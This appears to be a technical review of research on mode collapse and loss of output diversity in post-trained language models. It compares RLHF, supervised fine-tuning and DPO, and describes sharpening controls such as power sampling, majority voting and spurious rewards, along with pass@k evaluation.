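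### The text-davinci-002 episode

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer Janus described oddly fixed answers from OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 in a LessWrong post titled *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF*. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, for example, the model strongly favoured 97. As the title indicates, the supposed cause was RLHF.

Janus later corrected the claim that OpenAI had trained the model with RLHF in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI then disclosed that it had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Janus had discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had questioned the RLHF explanation, which seemed plausible because reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy.

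RLHF could still have contributed indirectly. A commenter reported that, according to Jan Leike of OpenAI, the highly rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had collapsed under RLHF, supervised fine-tuning on their outputs would have copied the collapse. The comments do not establish how OpenAI had trained those earlier models.

A later post from the AI safety company Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared text-davinci-002 with a base model and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. It measured next-token entropy on prompts asking for a random number. The RLHF model did not collapse onto 97, and across four prompts the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than the other two models'.

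Commenters objected that the post had first used davinci as the base model, although the two fine-tuned models came from code-davinci-002. The author added the right model, and the overall results changed little. Commenters also objected that there were very few prompts, and that a random number is a short answer with all its content in one token. One commenter found the poems of text-davinci-003 far more alike than those of text-davinci-002, and recalled the AI researcher Paul Christiano's example of a model whose stories all ended in a wedding party. Next-token entropy could miss both the similarity between poems and the repeated story ending. The author had tried comparing whole responses with embeddings, but gave up because similar responses had embeddings that were far apart.

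The comparison is decent evidence that RLHF has no special effect on a model's choice of random numbers, but almost no evidence about its effect on stories or poems. The original mistake also shows that evaluators cannot identify the training method from collapsed output alone, because different methods can produce the same output.

### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

Researchers who train the models themselves avoid this uncertainty. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They trained a reward model on 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and used it to train the fine-tuned model further with RLHF. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the fine-tuned model, without RLHF, generates 16 summaries and the reward model picks the one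 it scores highest.

GPT-4 judged the summaries against reference summaries. The RLHF model beat the supervised model on Reddit posts and on news articles, which were in neither model's fine-tuning data. Both models did worse on news by a similar amount, so RLHF improved summaries overall but not transfer. In a separate test of instruction following, the RLHF model transferred much better to the hardest new task, instructions with several steps.

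Kirk and colleagues measured variety by drawing 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at T = 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the supervised model's, in both word sequences and meaning. Across different posts, the RLHF model's summaries were only slightly less varied. Best-of-16 sampling was at least as varied across posts as the supervised model on these two measures, so selection by the reward model cannot on its own explain the RLHF model's slight loss of variety across posts.

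The loss of variety did not appear in every measure or task. Logical variety was about the same for all the models, and early tests on instruction following showed no meaningful differences. The researchers suspect their measures work poorly on the longer responses in that task.

Running both models at T = 1 also does not show how much of the difference a higher temperature would remove. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raised the temperature of a DPO-trained model to 1.4. Its stories about a doctor became more varied, but many contained strings of non-words, so raising the temperature is a crude way to restore variety in content.

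### The stage at which variety disappears

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the variety of answers across published checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open model family. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers. The table shows the distance in meaning between answers as a percentage of the base model's.

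| Training path | Change from supervised fine-tuning | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think models learned from about 2.3 million responses written by only two other models, and lost most of their variety at that stage. The Instruct path started from the Think model's supervised checkpoint and continued on data from more sources. This restored a median of 40% of the lost variety, but DPO then removed much of it again. Both paths used the same sequence of methods, but the effect of each stage differed between them. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mainly to the data, although the paths also had different starting points.

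The RL-Zero models, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, kept nearly all their variety, possibly because training changed them less. They scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K's school word problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model.

The creative writing results show the wedding-party problem in real data. From the base model to the final Think model, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. An evaluator who looked only at word sequences would have concluded that training made the stories more varied. Part of the rise in the word-sequence score may have occurred because the base model repeated phrases at the low temperature of 0.6. The stories also got better, since a judge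 model preferred the trained model's versions in more than 97% of comparisons.

### Convergence already present in base models

Supervised fine-tuning might create the preference for certain answers, or it might expose one the base model already had. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* with metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope.

After being fine-tuned on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other topics, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote 100 metaphors for each of the five topics. It developed a clear favourite image for four of them even though the training data contained none of the images being studied, so learning the format of the task was enough to bring these preferences out.

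They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the model's most common image for the topic, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the metaphors the model wrote after training. When it used the sixth most common image, the share was only 1% to 12%. The model did not pick up unlikely images based on food at all. After training on "Time is a sandwich", it still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors.

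Fortier and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up weakens that claim, because five to seven copies of the same food metaphor were enough to teach the model that metaphor. Real training sets contain millions of examples and may repeat an unusual answer far more often. The fine-tuning experiments also covered only one small model.

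Prompting alone gave more direct evidence. Given a plain request to complete a metaphor about time, the base model compared time to things ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. Two other base models, given the same opening, compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of cases. Pretraining data may include chatbot text, so the opening could be leading base models to imitate earlier fine-tuned models.

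If an image was already the base model's most common one, fine-tuning that makes it dominant is sharpening. But the most common image sometimes changed between the base model and its fine-tuned versions, and sharpening the distribution over images would not cause that. The base model's most common image also depended on the prompt, so an evaluator would need to compare the models under several prompts before deciding that training had changed how the images ranked.

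### Fine-tuning that corrects variety

Training can also move variety closer to a chosen target. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If people split evenly between two answers, the collision probability is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If a model splits 90% to 10%, it is 0.82. Dividing the model's value by the people's gives 1.64, so the model is less varied than the people it should represent. A ratio below 1 would mean that the model is too varied.

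Researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers from three large social surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After about 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. But smaller amounts of data could do harm. One model that had started near the human level reached a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

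Skobelev and colleagues studied programming problems by comparing the structure of programs instead of exact matches. Two models started out less varied than human programmers and two started out more varied, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards the human level. Supervised fine-tuning therefore does not inherently reduce variety, and its effect depends heavily on the number and variety of its examples. However, a ratio of 1 does not mean that the answers are right. If 70% of people answer yes and a model answers yes 30% of the time, both have a collision probability of 0.58.

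### Annotators who prefer typical text

The same reasoning does not apply to preference training, where the data themselves may favour common answers. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that people prefer familiar, easily processed text, so they rate typical responses higher even when others are just as good. The paper tests this on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the response with the higher probability under a base model, and this held for two base models.

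Suppose the reward for a response is its real quality plus α log p, where p is the original model's probability for the response and α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. As the first section explained, training with a penalty of strength β multiplies p by exp(reward/β), so the α log p term contributes a factor of p raised to the power α/β. Training therefore sharpens the distribution among responses of equal quality, making their new probabilities proportional to p raised to the power 1 + α/β.

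For example, suppose the original model knows four equally good jokes and tells them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. If α equals β, training squares and rescales these probabilities, which raises the first joke's share to 53% even though the raters never judged it funnier than the others. If α is nine times β, its share rises to 95%.

The size of this effect in practice is uncertain. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so their estimates can't be used directly in the formula. Raters' preferences also can't be the whole explanation, because the Think models lost most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences.

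### Training that favours the majority

Even if raters had no taste for typical text, the training objective could turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. Slocum and colleagues work through a case in which 80% of raters prefer response A to response B:

1. The reward model learns a gap in reward that matches the split, which is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.
2. Training multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by exp(1.39/β). With β = 0.1, a typical value, this is 4 to the power 10, or about a million.
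3. If the original model gave A and B equal probability, the trained model gives A 99.9999%.

By the same formula, a 51% majority would give A about 60% of the probability at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

Unlike sharpening, this training could make the model rank A first even if it had originally ranked A well below B. The model would then give less varied answers but reliably produce the one most people prefer.

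Rewarding all correct answers equally does not protect variety either, as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows. In the best solution, two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the original model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the original model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 2%, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If training removes all the wrong answers, the first correct answer rises to 94% and the second only to 6%.

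They tested this by rewarding Qwen2.5-3B equally for producing "1" or "2". In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually "1", which the original model had favoured. The formula does not fully explain this, since it predicts that the ratio of "2" to "1" should stay the same, so "2" should never overtake "1". Chance probably matters too, because an answer the model happens to sample more often also gets reinforced more often.

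GX-Chen and colleagues then raised the reward for correct answers that the original model rarely gave. In many runs, the model learned the task and still gave both numbers nearly equally often, so learning the task did not require losing variety.

Researchers disagree about what causes mode collapse. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty for moving away from the original model, because a single setting controls both how varied the trained model is and how close it stays to the original. Controlling the two separately gave them more variety for a smaller loss of quality than raising the temperature did. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and argues that the penalty only opposes it. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez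 and Buckley had already observed that maximising reward without a penalty leads to a degenerate model.

The two views are largely compatible, since the reward pushes towards one answer and a weak penalty fails to prevent it. But in experiments by Kirk and colleagues, a stronger penalty reduced both the quality of summaries and their variety for a given post. The formulas describe the best possible solution, which a real training run may never reach.

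### Removed errors, narrow defaults and lost abilities

On a question with one right answer, variety may drop because the model makes fewer mistakes. If 16 samples used to contain nine right answers and seven different wrong ones, and now contain 15 right answers and one wrong one, variety has fallen and the model is better. An evaluator can distinguish this from real narrowing by also measuring variety among only the correct responses.

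Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the drop in variety remained among correct responses on six tasks with checkable answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% remained, so nearly all of the drop came from removing errors. The share remaining was 57% to 64% for mathematics and 83% for IFEval, which tests whether responses follow formatting instructions. Less variety among correct solutions can still matter to someone who wants several methods or relies on repeated sampling.

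On open questions, the evaluator should check whether the missing answers come back when the prompt asks for them. If they return easily, they were missing only from the model's default behaviour. *Verbalized Sampling* uses a prompt that requests several responses with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time. The probabilities may add little, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for a list works about as well. On questions with many valid answers, a list of up to 100 from GPT-4o covered 93% of them, compared with 87% when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

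Heavier training can reduce a model's ability to give other answers on request, as well as shift its default answer. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly prompted to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed it. Further training on identification alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged.

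## Sharpening the original model as a control

Sharpening can make a model more confident, reduce the variety of its answers and raise its score. To find out how much of a gain sharpening could explain, an evaluator can sharpen the original model without using information about which answers are correct, then compare its score with the trained model's. If the scores match, sharpening is enough to explain the gain. If the sharpened model scores lower, something else must explain the rest of the gain, provided the sharpening worked properly.

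The simplest version of this control is lowering the original model's temperature. This sharpens each token's distribution separately, so long solutions also require methods that sharpen the distribution over whole responses or final answers.

### Two target distributions

The first section introduced the distributions that sharpening and reward-based training aim at. Written out in full, with p(y) for the original model's probability of a response y and r(y) for its reward, they are:

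Sharpened: q(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

Reward-tilted: q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Σ p(y′) exp(r(y′)/β)

Each sum runs over all possible responses y′, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger α sharpens more, and a smaller β gives the reward more influence.

The table shows both applied to question 3 from the first section, where the original model gives a wrong answer more probability than the right one. The right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong ones earn 0.

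| | Right answer | Leading wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Sharpened, α = 2 | 24% | 66% | 11% |
| Reward-tilted, β = 0.5 | 76% | 17% | 7% |
| Both together | 70% | 26% | 4% |

The reward multiplies the right answer's weight by e² = 7.39, from 0.3 to 2.22, which is 76% of the new total of 2.92.

Sharpening is a special case of the second formula. If the reward is the model's own log-probability, p × exp(log p/β) equals p raised to the power 1 + 1/β, so β = 1/3 gives α = 4. Researchers can therefore use the same training program for both and change only the reward.

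### The recovery rate

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, report the result of a control as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (control's accuracy − original's accuracy) / (trained model's accuracy − original's accuracy)

If the original model scores 60%, the trained model 80% and the control 70%, the control recovers 50% of the gain. This rate is negative if the control scores below the original model, and it means little when training barely raised the score, because the denominator is then close to zero.

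A high recovery rate shows that sharpening could produce a gain of that size, but not that training worked by sharpening. In the three-question example from the first section, the model with the access gain scored 6.7 points above the original, while squaring the original's probabilities added 10.4 points. The recovery rate is 156%, but training changed only the third question, and sharpening made that question worse while improving the first two. An evaluator should also check whether training and sharpening improved the same questions.

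The recovery rate also depends on how well the original model was tested. If a poor prompt lowers the original's score in the first example from 60% to 50% and leaves the other two scores unchanged, the rate rises from 50% to 67%. Understating the original's accuracy makes sharpening look like a better explanation than it is whenever the control scores below the trained model.

### Ways to sharpen a model

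| Control | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | Makes each next-token choice more peaked | Takes no account of what can follow a token |
| Majority vote | Samples many responses and takes the most common final answer | Needs short answers that a program can match |
| Beam search | Keeps the few most probable partial responses and extends them | Favours short responses |
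| Power sampling | Repeatedly rewrites parts of a response to approximate p^α | Needs much more computing and may stop far from its target |
| Entropy minimisation | Briefly trains the model to be more certain of its own tokens | Can do harm if it runs too long |

A majority vote sharpens the distribution over final answers. With enough samples, it returns the model's most probable answer, regardless of how many different solutions lead to it, so it also works for factual questions with short answers.

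Power sampling is the most elaborate control. Karan and Du built it as follows, with α = 4 and a limit of 3,072 tokens:

1. The original model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program compares the old and new versions and decides at random which to keep, with odds that favour the more probable one.
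4. After ten rewrites, the model adds another block and the process repeats.

The rule in step 3 comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution without summing over every possible outcome. In the simplest case, the model generates replacements at T = 1, and the program always keeps a new version that is more probable than the old one. It keeps a less probable version with probability equal to the ratio of the new version's probability to the old one's, raised to the power α − 1. At α = 4, for example, it keeps a version half as probable one time in eight.

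With enough rewrites, the results follow p^α exactly, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Karan and Du saw little improvement beyond ten rewrites per block. For their average response of 679 tokens, the procedure generates about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. By the same formula, a response of the maximum length needs 40 times as many.

### Power sampling on MATH500

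Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. They trained with GRPO on the MATH training set and tested both methods on MATH500. The table gives accuracy on a single try.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO | Recovery by power sampling |
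|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% | 86% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% | not meaningful |

Power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning for the two Qwen models. The Phi model's recovery rate would be 1,800%, but only because it gained just 0.6 points from GRPO.

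A lower temperature alone recovered 67% of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The remaining gain over the low-temperature score is 9.5 points, and power sampling recovers 61% of it. That is still a large share, but the drop from the 87% of the full gain that power sampling recovers shows how much the result depends on the starting temperature.

Power sampling also beat GRPO on the programming test HumanEval, scoring 57.3% against 53.7% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning on code, since the GRPO model was trained only on mathematics.

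Karan and Du also measured how probable each method's MATH500 responses were under the original model. GRPO's responses clustered where that probability was highest, and power sampling's were nearly as probable. This fits the sharpening explanation, but rewarding correct answers would have the same effect if the original model's most probable solutions were mostly right.

### Rewarding probability instead of correctness

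Mittal and colleagues compared the two explanations more directly by running two versions of the same reinforcement learning program, one that rewarded correct final answers and one that rewarded responses that were probable under the original model. The second reward sharpens the model without an answer key. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models for 500 steps and the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,000.

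The smaller models were tested on MATH-500 and Minerva Math, a set of 272 university-level problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was tested on harder competition problems from AIME and HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. The table gives accuracy on a single try, in percent.

| Method | MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | Minerva, Qwen2.5-3B | Minerva, Llama-3.2-3B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
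|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 38.2 | 23.0 | 10.8 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| Beam search | 69.2 | 44.8 | 24.6 | 15.4 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 65.8 | 46.3 | 30.7 | 19.3 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 |
| Reward for probability, best checkpoint | 63.5 | 40.9 | 25.2 | 12.2 | 35.4 | 28.5 | 13.6 |
| Reward for probability, last checkpoint | 19.6 | 1.9 | 10.4 | 0.4 | 12.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
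| Reward for correctness, last checkpoint | 66.9 | 51.5 | 27.2 | 19.2 | 40.9 | 32.2 | 16.6 |

On the easier problems, some form of sharpening often did as well as training on correctness. Beam search was ahead on MATH-500 for the Qwen model, and power sampling matched or beat the trained models on Minerva. On AIME and HMMT, beam search and power sampling barely helped and often made results worse. Training for probability did better there, but only at its best checkpoint, and it still scored lower than training on correctness. Finding that checkpoint requires checking answers, so even this version of the control uses some information about correctness.

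Training for probability collapsed because short responses tend to have higher probabilities. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than 1. Suppose a model can give a 10-token guess in which each token has a probability of 80%, or a 200-token solution in which each has a probability of 98%. The guess has a total probability of 10.7% and the solution 1.8%, even though each token in the solution is more probable. Raising both totals to the power α = 4 makes the guess about 1,400 times as likely as the solution.

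To test this explanation, Mittal and colleagues trained models on responses of a fixed length, ignoring the end-of-response token. The final Qwen checkpoint then scored 60.0% on MATH-500 instead of 19.6%, and the final Llama checkpoint scored 44.5% instead of 1.9%. In the collapsing runs, the average reward had kept rising, so training was optimizing its objective as intended. Power sampling may therefore work partly because ten rewrites per block leave it some distance from its target distribution.

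A gentler target also avoids much of the problem. When Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct towards p^1.25, the last checkpoint scored 35.2% on AIME 2024, 28.3% on AIME 2025 and 15.3% on HMMT. These scores recover 50%, 15% and 82% of the gains from training on correctness. The rates are rough because each test is small. Still, an evaluator who tried only α = 4 would have greatly underestimated what sharpening can do.

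### A check on the sampler

At α = 1 the target is the original distribution, so power sampling should score the same as ordinary sampling. In the experiments by Mittal and colleagues, it scored much lower:

| Test and model | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling, α = 1 | Power sampling, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B | 58.3% | 47.7% | 65.8% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 38.2% | 30.5% | 46.3% |
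| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 29.5% | 22.4% | 27.6% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 27.6% | 16.0% | 24.4% |
| HMMT 2025, Qwen3-4B | 9.4% | 5.5% | 6.9% |

Something in the sampler or its settings lowered accuracy by 4 to 12 points before any sharpening. Raising α from 1 to 4 improved accuracy on every test, including the three where power sampling still scored below ordinary sampling. Power sampling's failure on AIME and HMMT is therefore weak evidence against the sharpening explanation. Anyone who uses power sampling as a control should first run it at α = 1 and fix any gap between it and ordinary sampling.

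### Power sampling on harder problems

Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling again in the first of a series of experiments on what reinforcement learning changes. They trained three base models with GRPO and limited every method to 8,192 tokens. Power sampling used 16 blocks, ten rewrites per block and α = 4, as in Karan and Du's experiments. Ordinary sampling used T = 0.6.

| Test and model | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | GRPO |
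|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B-Base | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

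On MATH-500, power sampling added 2.35 to 3.50 points, recovering 18%, 19% and 27% of the gains from GRPO. On AIME, it did not consistently improve on ordinary sampling, and greedy decoding did at least as well in all but one case, where power sampling's lead was negligible.

The result differs from Karan and Du's 87% partly because the baselines differ. Their ordinary samples were more random, scoring close to what other researchers got from the same model at T = 1. At T = 0.6, ordinary sampling already captures some of the benefit of sharpening. The baseline cannot explain the whole difference, since power sampling recovered 61% of the gain in Karan and Du's experiment even when measured from a low-temperature baseline. The models and training runs also differed.

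AIME is harder for sharpening because these models rarely favour the right answer. Qwen3-4B-Base is right on about 71% of tries on MATH-500 but on only 10% across the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Raising probabilities to a power therefore mostly strengthens right answers on MATH-500 and wrong answers on AIME. An evaluator who runs the control only on MATH-500 could greatly overestimate how much sharpening explains on harder problems.

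Even on MATH-500, power sampling solved problems more reliably but did not solve more of them. Over eight runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, it solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling. Power sampling alone solved two problems, and ordinary sampling alone solved ten.

The token limit also lowered power sampling's scores on AIME. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% with ordinary sampling to 22.4% with power sampling, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. For Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling averaged 11.7% over the two AIME tests in the table. If 22.4% of its responses lacked an answer, and a longer limit made those responses correct as often as the rest, the average would rise to about 15%. GRPO averaged 23%, so the limit probably explains only part of the gap.

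In the same study, using the trained model's preferred token at about 4% of positions recovered 90.5% of the gain on the 120 AIME problems. The original model could therefore write most of a successful solution, but power sampling did not find the few token choices the solution needed.

### Majority votes for both models

Majority voting recovered 72% of the GRPO gain on the same AIME problems, where power sampling recovered very little. Averaged over the four years, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0% on a single try and 16.7% when it took the most common of 16 answers. The GRPO model scored 19.3% on a single try.

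That comparison gives the original model 16 tries and the trained model one. It shows whether someone could get the same accuracy without training, but not whether the trained model had only become sharper. If it had, voting would help it less than the original, and their accuracies would move closer together. The table therefore shows results with the same voting procedure applied to both models. The first five rows are from Mittal and colleagues, and the last is from Zhang and colleagues. The trained models are the ones rewarded for correctness.

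| Test and model | Trained model's lead on one try | Its lead when both vote |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B | 8.6 points | 5.8 points |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 6.2 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 11.4 | 8.9 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| HMMT 2025, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| AIME 2022–2025, Qwen3-4B-Base | 9.3 | 9.2 |

On MATH-500, voting removed between a third and a half of the lead, which suggests that much of the gain there came from sharpening. On the competition problems, most or all of the lead remained. Training had changed the most common answer on some of those problems, which sharpening over final answers cannot do. Since 16 votes only approximate the most common answer and the yearly tests are small, the overall pattern is more reliable than any single row.

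### Training a model to be more certain

Entropy minimisation changes the weights, as reinforcement learning does, but needs no reward. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model write responses, then trained it to lower the average entropy of its next-token probabilities over those responses. They trained for ten steps on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail.

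Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B more certain raised its MATH500 score from 53.0% to 78.8%. This recovered the whole gain from reinforcement learning on about 1,200 problems, which brought the same model to 78.6%.

The result depends heavily on the model. The next table gives the average over six tests of mathematics, logic and programming.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2% | 51.1% |
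| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, already trained by reinforcement learning | 49.3% | 44.5% |

These are peak scores, so they overstate how well the method works. Changing only the random seed could change the average score by as much as a factor of two. Accuracy peaked at about ten steps and then fell, while entropy kept falling. Gao and colleagues conclude that the method reshapes the model's distribution rather than teaching it anything.

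The method also uses some correctness information. Gao and colleagues chose the training problem by sampling answers to many problems, checking them and picking one that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. A stricter control would use a randomly chosen problem and a number of steps fixed in advance.

In temperature sweeps, models trained to minimise entropy got worse as the decoding temperature rose, whereas those trained by reinforcement learning often improved. Gao and colleagues suggest that rewards move useful tokens from low in the ranking to the middle, where a higher temperature makes them easier to reach, but they did not test this directly. A higher temperature could also help a model by breaking it out of repetitive text, so the pattern suggests but does not prove that reinforcement learning did more than sharpen the original model.

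### Random and incorrect rewards

Another control is to run the full reinforcement learning procedure with rewards that carry little or no information about correctness. Unlike power sampling, this also captures changes in format, length and style. The main example is *Spurious Rewards*, whose disputed starting score was discussed earlier. The table shows the gains it reports for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, with recovery rates added.

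| What earned a reward | Gain | Share of the gain from correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points | 100% |
| The original model's most common answer in 64 samples | 27.1 | 93% |
| A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 | 83% |
| Chance, with 50% probability | 21.4 | 74% |
| Any answer inside the requested box | 13.8 | 47% |

The last row suggests that nearly half of the gain could come from learning the expected answer format. All these shares depend on the starting score of 49.4%. With the higher starting score that other researchers measured, the share for random rewards would fall from 74% to 46%.

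Part of the improvement came with a change of style. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python-like code in its solutions without running it. Before training, 65% of its responses contained such code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the responses without code. After training with random rewards, the share with code rose to over 90%. Even if every response had used code and the accuracy of code responses had stayed at 60.9%, overall accuracy would have risen by only 11.5 points, so the other ten points of the gain must have come from something else.

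*Reasoning or Memorization* offers contamination as the main explanation, meaning that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model reproduced none word for word and answered 2.0% correctly. Sharpening could easily raise the score on a problem whose solution the model has memorised, because the right answer may already have a high probability.

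The rule that limits each update could then have amplified those memorised answers. It stops reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by 20%. A token that starts at 50% reaches this limit at 60%, but one that starts at 85% would have to reach 102%, so random rewards can keep pushing it upwards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the network's internal layers and also traces the gains to memorised answers.

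Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this account. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Removing the limit often improved accuracy while entropy rose, and keeping it lowered entropy but sometimes reduced accuracy. Gains from random rewards therefore don't always come from sharpening, so an evaluator who uses this control should also measure entropy.

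They also argue that contamination cannot be the full explanation, because a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained from random rewards too. This example is weakened by the signs of contamination on MATH500 that they report in both the model it was built from and DeepSeek-R1. They add that the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, although possibly contaminated, failed to make similar gains, which suggests that a model's strength on the training problems matters as well. *Spurious Rewards* found that this model did improve, but more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the cause unresolved because the experiments used different prompts, models and limits on updates.

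The control is much easier to interpret on problems that the model cannot have seen. The arithmetic experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization* used such problems and gave partial credit for close answers. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these gains faded as the number of steps increased. With accurate rewards, the model's average score rose above the best of 16 samples from the original model.

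## Repeated sampling: what the original model could already do

A sharpened control raises the probability of answers the original model already favours. Repeated sampling is a broader test because it can also find right answers that the original model gives only rarely. An evaluator draws many responses to each question from the original and fine-tuned models, and counts a question as solved if at least one response is right.

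### Computing pass@k

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each try, at least one of k independent tries is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the average of this probability over all the questions in a test, so pass@1 is ordinary sampled accuracy.

The evaluator doesn't know p. Drawing exactly k responses gives only a yes or no for each question, which is a noisy estimate. The standard method draws n responses, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones and computes

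pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. With 10 responses, 2 of them right, and k = 3, it is 56/120, so pass@3 is 53.3%. Putting c/n = 0.2 into the first formula would give 48.8%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the standard estimator is unbiased.

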